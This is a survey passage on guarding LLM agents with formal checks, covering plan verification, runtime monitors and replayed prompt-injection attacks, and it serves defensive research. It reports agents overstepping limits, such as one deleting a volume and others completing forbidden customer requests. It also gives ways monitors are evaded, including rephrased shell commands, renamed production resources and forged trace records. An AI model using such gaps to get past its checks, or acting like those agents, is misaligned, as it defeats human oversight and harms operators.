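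A model can reduce the data needed, because it calculates the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of more common ones. Under rule B, the risk is the share of requests that refer to production times the square of the check's error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past requests referred to production, and 30 of 300 checks on known production volumes were wrong. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are 6.5% and 14%, so the risk could be 0.065 × 0.14² ≈ 0.0013, which is above the limit. With 3,000 requests and 1,000 checks at the same rates, the upper ends fall to about 5.8% and 12%, and the risk calculated from them falls to about 0.0008. The team can run all these checks without deleting anything.

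This saving depends on the checks erring independently. Testing them one at a time can't confirm that, so the team has to run pairs of checks on the same volume and count how often both are wrong.

### When the estimate lapses

Each probability in a learned chain combines how often the agent picks an action with what the action leads to:

P(*s*′ | *s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × P(*s*, *a*, *s*′), summed over all actions *a*

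A new language model or an edited prompt changes π, the agent's strategy, and a change to a tool affects the other factor. New users bring different tasks, which can change the overall violation rate even if the agent and its tools stay the same. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the rate was 3% for debugging and 100% for communication, so the average depends almost entirely on the mix of tasks. After any such change, the count of clean runs has to start again, so a team that edits its prompt every week would need 3,000 new runs a week.

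An MDP learned from logs should stay more accurate when the language model changes, because it estimates only what each action leads to. But its estimates can still be wrong if the state omits something relevant. For example, if the old agent always read a volume's description before deleting it, and the state doesn't record this, the logs will contain only harmless deletions and the MDP will give "delete" a risk of 0. The same action will be riskier for a new agent that doesn't read the description.

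The monitor itself changes the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues learned their chains before deployment and didn't update them, so the chains can't predict how an agent will react to a warning.

Software can detect some of these changes. Koohestani and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all transitions in a run and compare the product with those of earlier runs after the same number of steps. An unusually low product suggests that the model no longer fits, but it doesn't measure the new risk.

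Probabilities are harder to estimate for attacks because attackers choose inputs to make the agent misbehave. Suppose an agent has read 10,000 ordinary web pages and never followed an instruction hidden in one. An attacker can write a page, test it on a copy of the agent and revise it until the agent obeys. The results from ordinary pages put no upper limit on how often the agent will obey that page.

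### One agent's record or every strategy

Rule A, which requires two "staging" reports but ignores "production" reports, illustrates the difference between a statistical and a worst-case bound. Suppose the logs come from an agent that checks twice and gives up unless both reports are "staging". A chain learned from enough of these logs would give a risk of about 0.0005, which is correct for this agent. After an update, the agent keeps checking until it has two "staging" reports. Rule A permits this, and the risk rises to 0.05, a hundred times the estimate. The worst-case bound for rule A is 0.05 both before and after the update, because it covers every strategy the rule permits.

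Running a worst-case query on a learned MDP only partly solves the problem. If no agent in the logs overwrote a volume, the model has no "overwrite" action, so the maximum over all strategies leaves it out. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss behaviour absent from the logs.

A gate is safer if it keeps the hand-written model with free choice and uses logs only to estimate probabilities that neither the agent nor an attacker can influence. The model checker should then use the upper ends of the confidence intervals. In the staging example, the check's error rate can be estimated from logs if attackers can't edit the labels it reads. The 5% share of production requests can't be if attackers can submit requests, because they could make every request refer to production. In that case, with an error rate of up to 12%, the risk after two "staging" reports is up to 0.12²,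 or about 0.014, and the gate would need four reports to get it below 0.001.

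## Verifying a whole plan before the first action

The worst-case bound for rule A is a hundred times the risk from an agent that checks the staging volume exactly twice and deletes it only if both reports are "staging". If an agent commits to this behaviour in advance, a checker can prove the lower figure. To make this commitment, the agent has to write its plan in a form that a program can analyse, and then follow the plan.

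### What makes a plan checkable

Agents often write plans as prose, such as "make sure the volume is the staging one, then delete it". A program can't verify this sentence, because it doesn't specify which tool performs the check or what happens if the result is "production". A checkable plan needs four things:

- explicit steps, each with a named tool and its arguments;
- branches that cover every possible result;
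- guards, which are conditions on earlier results that a program can evaluate, such as report = "staging";
- a contract for each tool, with its precondition and postcondition.

The checker needs contracts because no tool has run yet. It has to check the plan against every result that the postconditions allow. If a contract guarantees only that a tool returns some text, the checker can prove very little about the steps that follow. A contract that guarantees more than the tool delivers is also a problem, because the proof then relies on behavior that the real tool doesn't have.

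Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gave formal safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task. Soteria is an attempt to provide them.

### A cancellation plan with a missing step

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use the example of an airline agent that receives the request "Cancel reservation RES123". The airline's policy has two relevant rules. The agent must first verify that the passenger hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. (The full policy has exceptions, for instance for business class.)

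The agent writes its plan in a small language that resembles Python. The result is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure. Each edge makes at most one tool call and may have a guard. The agent's first plan looks like this:

| State | Facts established on arrival | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| *lookup* | The reservation ID is valid | Fetch the reservation |
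| *check age* | The reservation's details | Compute the hours since booking |
| *check rules* | The details and the hours | Go to *do cancel* if hours ≤ 24, otherwise to *not permitted* |
| *do cancel* | As above, and hours ≤ 24 | Cancel the reservation |
| *done* | The reservation is cancelled | End |
| *not permitted* | Hours > 24 | End |

The plan never checks whether the passenger has flown. Someone who booked in the morning and flew at noon could cancel the trip that evening.

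The middle column describes what He and colleagues call the symbolic state, written Σ(*s*) for a state *s*. It is a formula that covers every combination of values the plan's variables can have at that point. Soteria computes these formulas from the start of the plan onwards. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, and a branch adds its guard. If several routes lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or".

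### Contracts, progress and compliance

Soteria turns its requirements into formulas and passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that in turn uses the solver Z3.

The contract check requires every call to meet the tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* from state *s* under guard *g*, Dafny must prove:

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* → *P*ₐ(*v*)

Here *P*ₐ is the precondition of *a*. For a payment tool, it might require a positive amount and a valid payment method.

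The progress check looks for places where the plan could get stuck. Some values must satisfy Σ(*s*), since otherwise no run can reach *s*. At least one guard must also hold for all values that can occur there:

Σ(*s*) → (*g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The cancellation plan passes because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If the agent had written "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have matched neither condition.

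The compliance check concerns the company's rules. The rule about flown flights has the same form as the approval rule for deletions:

∀*r*. G (cancel(*r*) → O unflown(*r*))

Here unflown(*r*) means that the flown-status tool returns "true" for reservation *r*. Dafny doesn't have LTL's temporal operators, so Soteria adds variables that exist only in the proof. One counts the steps, and a log for each relevant tool stores the step, arguments and result of every call. At each end state of the plan, Dafny must then prove that for every entry in the cancellation log, the flown-status log has an entry with a lower step number, the same reservation and the result "true".

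In *done*, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log is empty. The proof fails, and Soteria returns the plan to the agent with the name of the broken rule. The repaired plan needs both the missing call and a branch that refuses the cancellation if the tool returns "false".

Some rules restrict where a value can come from. For example, the amount of a refund must come from the reservation, so that the agent can't invent it. To check these rules, Soteria records which tools contributed to each variable, but not which individual calls. A plan that looks up two reservations could therefore refund one with the amount from the other and still pass.

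Two other systems check where data comes from and where it may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL, a defence against instructions that attackers hide in data. It translates a plan into a finite model labelled with the origin of each value, then runs the model checker nuXmv on it. When a plan fails, the agent can use the counterexample to repair it. *SPA* (2026) checks the steps in order, in a single pass. It rejects the plan if a tool would receive data that is too confidential for it or not trustworthy enough. If a branch depends on untrusted data, the steps inside it are also labelled untrusted.

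### Repairs and reusable sub-plans

The agent has eight retries to produce a plan that passes. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the unproved rules. A run-time monitor also checks each call against all the rules and blocks any call that breaks one, whether or not the plan passed.

Long plans are hard to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellation and refund. Each has its own contract and proof. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny then uses only the sub-plan's contract.

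He and colleagues tested the library with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which retries can fix more easily than structural errors.

The plans can't contain loops, so a plan can't repeat a check until it happens to pass, but it also can't poll a slow server until a backup finishes.

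### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested four models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures with files, terminals and documents. They compared Soteria with four alternatives: no guardrail, a language model as judge (NeMo Guardrails), and two run-time monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. They counted no violations with Soteria for any model or benchmark, while the best alternative had violations in 7% of tasks.

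The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. "Safe" means the agent completed the task without a violation.

| Benchmark | No guardrail, completed | No guardrail, safe | Best alternative, safe | Soteria, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

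The retail gain comes mostly from completing more tasks. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. In one case it made 11 lookups for an exchange and gave up before making the exchange. Without a plan, it made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. It always made the change when it had a plan that specified the final call.

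On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent completed 13 tasks, five of them safely, while the agent with Soteria completed eight, all safely. Three extra safe tasks are weak evidence of an improvement. Many Toolathlon rules require precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it or reading a file back afterwards. An agent that skips them may still produce the right file, so some users would prefer the unguarded agent because it completed more tasks.

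### What the proof contributes

He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks, using two of the smaller models.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, safe | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash, safe | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the run-time monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

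Verification alone reduced violations by only three for each model. One likely reason is that many plans don't pass without sub-plans. But GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations with sub-plans, when almost all of its plans passed, because the agent receives its plan as guidance and can make other calls. The proof covers only runs that follow the plan, and the drop to zero violations comes from the monitor. No configuration used the monitor without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much the plan adds to the monitor.

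The main results also come from a single attempt per task. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's safe success rate on the airline tasks averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap. The much larger gains for Opus were not tested in repeated runs.

Planning makes conversations more expensive because Soteria writes a new plan each time the user replies. With Opus, the average cost rose from $0.32 to $0.80 for an airline task and from $0.37 to $0.64 for a retail task. Planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43, in part because the agent wasted fewer steps.

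### Zero violations of which rules

He and colleagues scored conformance with the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, so a correctly working monitor should score close to 100% whether or not the formulas capture the policy. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. That is a sensible way to improve a set of rules, but the final set benefited from the test tasks.

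Some of the formulas are looser than the policy. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As the paper lists them, one formula accepts either amount and another requires that the flight be cancelled or delayed. Neither connects the amount to the reason, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for every delay and still get a perfect score.

Other rules only match text. One forbids deleting resources on a server cluster if the name of their group contains "prod", so it doesn't protect a production system named "live". Another rule, against destructive shell commands, checks for `rm -rf` and three similar strings. The command `rm -r -f data` contains none of them but has the same effect as `rm -rf data`.

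The proof also depends on the contracts. If a tool returns a result that violates its postcondition, Soteria aborts the run because the plan's proof relies on that postcondition. Soteria can't detect a result that meets the postcondition but is false, such as "not flown" for a flight that has landed.

### Workflows that developers draw in advance

Some agents already have an explicit graph because a developer has fixed the order of the steps, and the language model does the work within each one. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts such graphs from four popular frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, so developers don't have to rewrite a workflow by hand in a model checker's language.

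Their tool looks for structural faults, such as a step with no way out. In one workflow that sorts email, the developer had forgotten to connect the "draft" step to the "send" step, so ordinary messages would never get a reply. The tool can also check that every route to a sensitive tool passes through a human step. It deletes the human steps from the graph and tests whether any path still leads from the start to the sensitive tool. To check rules about the order of steps, it combines the graph with an automaton, as model checkers do.

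Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with typical faults built in. It found structural faults in five and found that ten had no human step, although some of those ten arguably didn't need one. This test shows that the checks work, but it doesn't measure how common such faults are. On synthetic graphs, the structural checks took about 0.1 seconds for 5,000 steps.

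The tool explores every route in the graph, including those that the branch conditions rule out, so it can raise false alarms. The authors didn't measure how many. For LangGraph, the tool recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it can also miss a human step or mistake another step for one.

One of the 15 sample rules shows how easily such a check can pass the wrong workflow. The "deploy approval" rule requires an approval after each deployment instead of before it. The automaton is weaker still. It reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once without approval passes.

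### Translating a finished plan

If the agent has written its plan in prose, a language model can translate it into a formal model. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems. The language model turned each plan into a Kripke structure, a graph of states, each labelled with the facts that hold in it. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan reached its goal. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language model directly whether the plan was valid.

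| Model | Method | No usable answer | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checker | 34.61% | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o | Asked directly | 0% | 79.95 |
| GPT-5 | Model checker | 6.87% | 96.30 |
| GPT-5 | Asked directly | 0% | 99.65 |

The F1 score combines the share of valid plans the method recognised with how often it was right when it called a plan valid. It leaves out cases with no usable answer, which makes the model checker look better than it was. Asking the model directly still gave better results with both models, and GPT-5 took a third of the time that way. NuSMV doesn't make logical mistakes, so the errors must come from the translation. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. Soteria avoids this problem for plans because the agent writes the formal version itself and then works from it, but Soteria still has to translate the rules.

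*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate both the plan and the user's rules. It is designed for everyday planning, such as cooking for guests with different diets. GPT-4 drafts a plan and turns the user's wishes into LTL using templates. The user confirms each rule in plain English, and PRISM then checks the plan. If the plan fails, GPT-4 gets up to two more attempts. The paper describes no similar confirmation for the translated plan.

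The templates themselves contain mistakes. The one for a dinner party at 6 pm on Wednesday reads:

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

Taken literally, the condition is that it is always 6 pm on Wednesday. This never holds, so the rule is vacuous. Even if G applied to the whole formula, the rule would accept a party on Thursday, because F allows any later time.

Users can also set how strictly each rule applies. The system then checks a random selection of rules, and stricter rules are more likely to be selected. One participant, planning how to escort patients through a hospital, set the rule that nobody walks alone to 70%, so a plan could pass without PRISM having checked that rule. This may be acceptable when planning a dinner, but not when the plan includes deleting something.

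Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than GPT-4 alone. The researchers didn't count how many plans broke a rule.

### Proving the guard correct

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the gate's code, not the agent's plan. A language model turns a request such as "no email to outside addresses" into a Python function and formal conditions on its inputs and output. After automatic tests, the verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the code. The finished function checks each action before the agent takes it, so the method doesn't require a plan.

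On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0% with all four models, but so did a simple alternative in which a language model judged each action directly. VeriGuard completed more tasks than this alternative, for example 85.1% against 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, attacks stopped succeeding before the formal proof was added.

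The proof also leaves two gaps. A language model writes the conditions, so a person has to confirm that they match the request. At run time, a language model also reads the agent's output and fills in the function's arguments. If it enters "staging" for a production volume, the function will correctly apply the rule to the wrong value.

### Plans that take shape during execution

Most agents don't commit to a plan. An agent fixing a failed deployment reads an error message, opens the file named in it, and only then knows what to try next. Before the first call, it could only write a plan like "investigate and repair", which is too vague for a checker to prove anything useful about.

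A Soteria plan can let the language model choose among data, such as a list of flights, as long as the choice meets a stated condition, such as having enough seats. Dafny assumes the condition holds, and Soteria checks it during the run. This works if the model is choosing a value. If it also has to choose the next tool, the plan would need a branch for every tool it might pick, and for every tool it might pick after that.

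A general-purpose tool causes the same difficulty. The contract for "run a shell command" can't guarantee much about what the command will do, so a plan with such a step either fails the check or passes because the rules don't cover shell commands.

An agent's plan can also change during a run. A developer's workflow may allow new steps to be added to the graph, and Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees then no longer hold unless the tool checks the new graph. Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified plan. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, this mode blocks the lookup, even though it is harmless. The guided mode that He and colleagues recommend for ordinary use allows the lookup, but the plan then no longer describes the whole run.

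The PocketOS agent had a routine task in the staging environment, and a plan for that task would not have needed to include deleting a volume. In strict mode, the gate would have refused the deletion simply because it was not in the plan. But the agent decided to delete the volume only after it found mismatched credentials. If it had been free to depart from its plan, a gate could have caught the deletion only when the agent proposed it.

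## Checking each tool call while the agent runs

If an agent has no fixed plan, a gate can check its tool calls only one at a time. For many rules, the monitor that does this can be very small.

### A monitor for one approval and one deletion

Take the rule that one approval permits one deletion. For each volume, the monitor needs three states:

- *closed*: there is no unused approval;
- *open*: an operator has approved a deletion that hasn't happened yet;
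- *violated*: the agent has deleted the volume without an unused approval.

An approval moves the monitor from *closed* to *open*, and a deletion moves it back to *closed*. A deletion in *closed* moves it to *violated*, where it stays. All other events leave the state unchanged. This includes a second approval in *open*, so two approvals in a row allow only one deletion.

For each proposed call, the gate looks up the next state and blocks the call if that state is *violated*. Suppose an agent manages volumes A and B and proposes five calls. The table shows the states after each call.

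| Proposed call | Verdict | Volume A | Volume B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request approval for A (operator agrees) | Allow | *open* | *closed* |
| 2. Delete B | Block | *open* | *closed* |
| 3. Delete A | Allow | *closed* | *closed* |
| 4. Delete A again | Block | *closed* | *closed* |
| 5. Request approval for B (operator agrees) | Allow | *closed* | *open* |

Each volume has its own copy of the automaton, so the approval for A doesn't cover B in the second call. A blocked call must not change the state, because it never ran. If the monitor recorded the second call as a deletion, B would stay in *violated* permanently, and the later approval would have no effect. ContrAgent, the gate by Xiao and colleagues, therefore removes rejected calls from its trace.

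Approvals and deletions should change the state at different moments. An approval should count only after the operator answers, since the operator may refuse. A deletion should use up its approval as soon as the gate allows the deletion, so that two deletions sent together can't share an approval.

The automaton for a long formula can have a huge number of states. ContrAgent avoids building it by storing a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy and updating this formula after every call. For the rule "no deletion before an approval", a read leaves the formula unchanged, an approval changes it to "true", and a deletion without approval changes it to "false", so the gate blocks that deletion. The time per check doesn't depend on the length of the trace. ContrAgent keeps sums and counts in separate counters, so a spending cap needs only one comparison per call.

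This method can detect a problem late. Suppose one rule requires the agent to deploy a program eventually and another forbids deploying it. No run can satisfy both, but the stored formula doesn't simplify to "false" until the agent proposes to deploy, possibly after hours of work. A search for contradictions before the agent started would have found the conflict.

### What blocking can and can't enforce

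In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only stop runs, it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the calls so far, and stopping a run at some call also rules out every way the run could have continued. Every run it rejects therefore has a definite call at which it became unacceptable. A liveness rule such as "a confirmation eventually follows every refund" has no such call, because the confirmation could still come later.

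A gate also can't enforce some safety properties. "The confirmation follows within an hour" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but that moment is the end of the hour, and a gate can't keep time from passing.

A gate that can edit the trace can enforce more rules. Suppose a receipt must follow every charge to a customer's card. If the gate can add calls, it can send the receipt itself. If it can hold calls back, it can delay the charge until the agent also proposes the receipt, then run both. If the agent never proposes a receipt, the gate never runs the charge, so the rule still holds.

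Both kinds of editing are awkward with a language model. The gate can send the receipt only if it has the right address and amount and the receipt tool works. Holding back the charge breaks the agent loop, because the model normally receives the result of one call before it generates the next.

ContrAgent can instead enforce a stricter rule that the receipt must be the agent's next call. This is a safety property, so the gate can block every other call until the agent sends the receipt. The gate still can't force the agent to send it before the session ends.

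### Trigger rules in AgentSpec

A developer can also program such checks without temporal logic. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for this purpose. (AgentSpec is one of the monitors that He and colleagues compared with Soteria.) Each rule names an event, a list of conditions and a response. A rule for volumes could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger DeleteVolume
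check !has_unused_approval
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a deletion, AgentSpec checks for an unused approval. If there is none, it prompts the user to confirm the deletion. A rule can also stop the run, execute a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider.

The condition is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. It can take history into account, but the developer has to write that logic in ordinary code. The rule above is easy to read, but whether it gives the right result depends entirely on `has_unused_approval`, which AgentSpec does not verify.

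Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of the unsafe executions. In their results, though, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share exceeds 90% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested bug. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The code test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

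In a second test, with a simulated household robot, the rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks completed to 0% in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which allows pouring liquid only onto objects on an approved list such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. The authors wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so these results show how well AgentSpec handles known dangers. When they had OpenAI's o1 write rules instead, it turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

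### Agent-C's query to the solver

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, replaces handwritten history checks with a query to the solver Z3. Its specification language has five temporal predicates:

| Predicate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | Some call to a tool meets a condition |
| Before | Each call to one tool has an earlier matching call to another |
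| After | Each call to one tool has a later matching call to another |
| Seq | Two calls occur in a given order |

The rule that a deletion needs an approval for the same volume becomes:

`Before(delete(vol = v), True, approve(vol = w), v == w)`

"True" means that the rule applies to every deletion. Agent-C translates the specification into first-order logic, with the positions of the calls as numbers:

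∀*t*. delete(*v*) at *t* → ∃*t*′ < *t*. approve(*v*) at *t*′

None of the five predicates restricts what may happen between the two calls, so "no deletion since the approval" can't be translated directly. A designer could have the approval tool keep a list of unused approvals, which Agent-C could then query as part of the tool's state.

For each proposed call, Z3 receives the trace with the call added, written ⟦τ + call⟧, and the specification, written ⟦Ψ⟧. It then looks for a solution to:

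⟦τ + call⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧

Z3 solves for the rest of the run. Suppose step 0 approved volume A, and the agent now proposes to delete volume B at step 1. The rule requires an approval of B before step 1, but the only earlier step approved A. No later step can change that, so Z3 finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent instead proposes to delete A, one solution is to end the run right after the deletion.

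Agent-C requires only one possible continuation to comply with the rules. If it required every continuation to comply, the gate would block almost every call, because an agent could always break a rule later. Requiring only one is lenient, though, because the solver may pick a continuation in which the agent does everything right from then on. MENTOR's shield, which treats the environment as an opponent, is stricter.

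Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 confirms that a solution exists. If Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that Agent-C accepts.

### Resampling a rejected call

When Agent-C rejects a call, it has the language model generate another. Whether Agent-C can control the generation determines how much of the call the model must rewrite.

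With an open-weight model, Agent-C generates the tool's name, then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C discards only that argument. Once the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the specification. If the check fails, Agent-C goes back to just before the tool's name and samples again, penalizing the choice that failed.

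Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt when it works with closed models, because the companies that host them don't expose all the token probabilities. In both modes, it gives up after a fixed number of attempts and adds an error message to the trace, which the model can read before its next call.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did better on retail tasks when Agent-C could go back to an earlier point than when the model had to start over. It generated an average of 18 rejected tokens per request instead of 257, and its safe success rate was 42.1% instead of 36.5%.

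### Results on τ-bench

The researchers tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which a simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. The table gives the results with and without Agent-C.

| Tasks | Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
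| All 199 | Conformance | 77.4% → 100% | 83.7% → 100% |
| Retail | Conformance | 93.0% → 100% | 91.9% → 100% |
| Retail | Safe success | 76.5% → 80.5% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline | Conformance | 70.0% → 100% | 71.3% → 100% |
| Airline | Safe success | 42.0% → 43.5% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Adversarial retail | Conformance | 23.5% → 100% | 70.6% → 100% |
| Adversarial airline | Conformance | 47.1% → 100% | 78.4% → 100% |

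Without Agent-C, the adversarial tasks lower overall conformance, especially for Claude. Claude completed the harmful request in 5 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

Any gate that works correctly should reach 100% on its own specifications, as with Soteria's monitor, so the change in completed tasks is more informative. According to the paper's summary, the completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The detailed results for the 165 ordinary tasks work out somewhat lower, at 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. By either count, the agents completed a few more tasks overall with violations blocked.

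Weaker models gained much more. Qwen3-32B's safe success rate on retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with Agent-C, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better, at 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%. AgentSpec's conformance was only 84% in retail and 79% in airline, but Agent-C's researchers wrote the AgentSpec rules. An AgentSpec condition can be any Python function, so the violations may come from those rules rather than from AgentSpec itself.

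Some policies in τ-bench require the customer's confirmation, which arrives as ordinary text. The researchers gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", to record the confirmation in the trace. The language model decides when to call this tool, so if it misreads a customer's reply, it can record an approval that the customer never gave. The solver's check for an approval in the trace will then pass.

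### Time per call

The checks themselves are fast. The table gives measured times. Those for MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic, are converted from the events per second that Kekatos and colleagues reported.

| Gate or monitor | What it checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions for a coding agent | 2.83 ms (mean) |
| AgentSpec | Conditions for a household robot | 1.11 ms (mean) |
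| ContrAgent | A call against 38 to 65 contracts | 0.10 ms (median) |
| ContrAgent | A call against 43 contracts on τ²-bench | 0.59 ms (median) |
| MonPoly | An event in recorded attacks | 0.006 to 0.02 ms |

For comparison, AgentSpec's coding agent took 25.4 seconds per task on average. On τ²-bench, 99% of ContrAgent's checks took no more than about 1.4 ms. Asking a hosting provider for a volume's current status would probably take much longer than any of these checks.

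*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports only the time for whole tasks. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a gate. The difference includes the time for the solver, resampling and any extra steps the agent took, so it is a poor measure of the solver's time alone.

### Replaying recorded attacks

τ-bench mostly tests whether agents follow procedures. To find out whether formal monitors also catch attacks, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs without running any agent. AgentDojo has published about 36,700 runs, and the main results come from 6,899 of them, all by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers also replayed 483 attack chains from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

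The five general rules require approval before the agent destroys something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes a device or setting. The rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 STAC chains (71.8%). MonPoly, its formally verified core, and a separately developed monitor called DejaVu were run independently and gave the same count, so a programming error in the monitor is unlikely. Results on AgentDojo varied widely across its four settings.

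| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, a simple keyword filter would have performed as well. In banking, both customers and attackers send money, and the rules flagged nearly all attacks and most of the legitimate work. The overall rate of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%) is also uncertain because it is based on only 123 harmless runs.

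In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the harmful call, and in another 17.7% one fired at that call. Some of the early firings may not have been responses to the attack, because the agent was also working on the user's own task, and a rule that responds to every email or payment may have fired on a legitimate step.

The translation from tool names to events also caused trouble, although the temporal logic was correct. The researchers had listed "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Their software also matched those letters in names such as "invite_user_to_slack" and counted 595 such calls as approvals. Each one stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of its run. After the fix, the share of attacks flagged in the Slack setting rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

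### Rules that use the trace

A more specific rule for banking flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent has read, so whether a transfer is allowed depends on what happened earlier in the run. Compared with the general rule on moving money, this rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

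But an attacker can write part of that history. When Kekatos and colleagues inserted a fake account record naming the attacker as a recipient into the trace, the rule missed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This blocked the fake record without changing the results on the original runs. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the rule.

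Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs, with far fewer false alarms. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. It blocks a call with outside effects if the target is untrusted and isn't among the legitimate targets for the task. Across 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the false-positive rate was 0.8%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent.

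The 0.8% isn't comparable with the 29.3%, because ContrAgent took its legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A gate in real use has no reference solutions, so somebody would have to work out from each request which accounts and addresses the agent may contact. Mistakes would lead to missed attacks or false alarms.

The choice of rules made an even larger difference on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs with safety labels. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs, while ContrAgent flagged 87.0% using rules derived from the benchmark's own list of risks.

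A single rule can also dominate a conformance score. ContrAgent examined recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each τ²-bench task four times, and found no task that the agent had completed all four times without a violation. Nearly all the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the agent completed 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks all four times without a violation.

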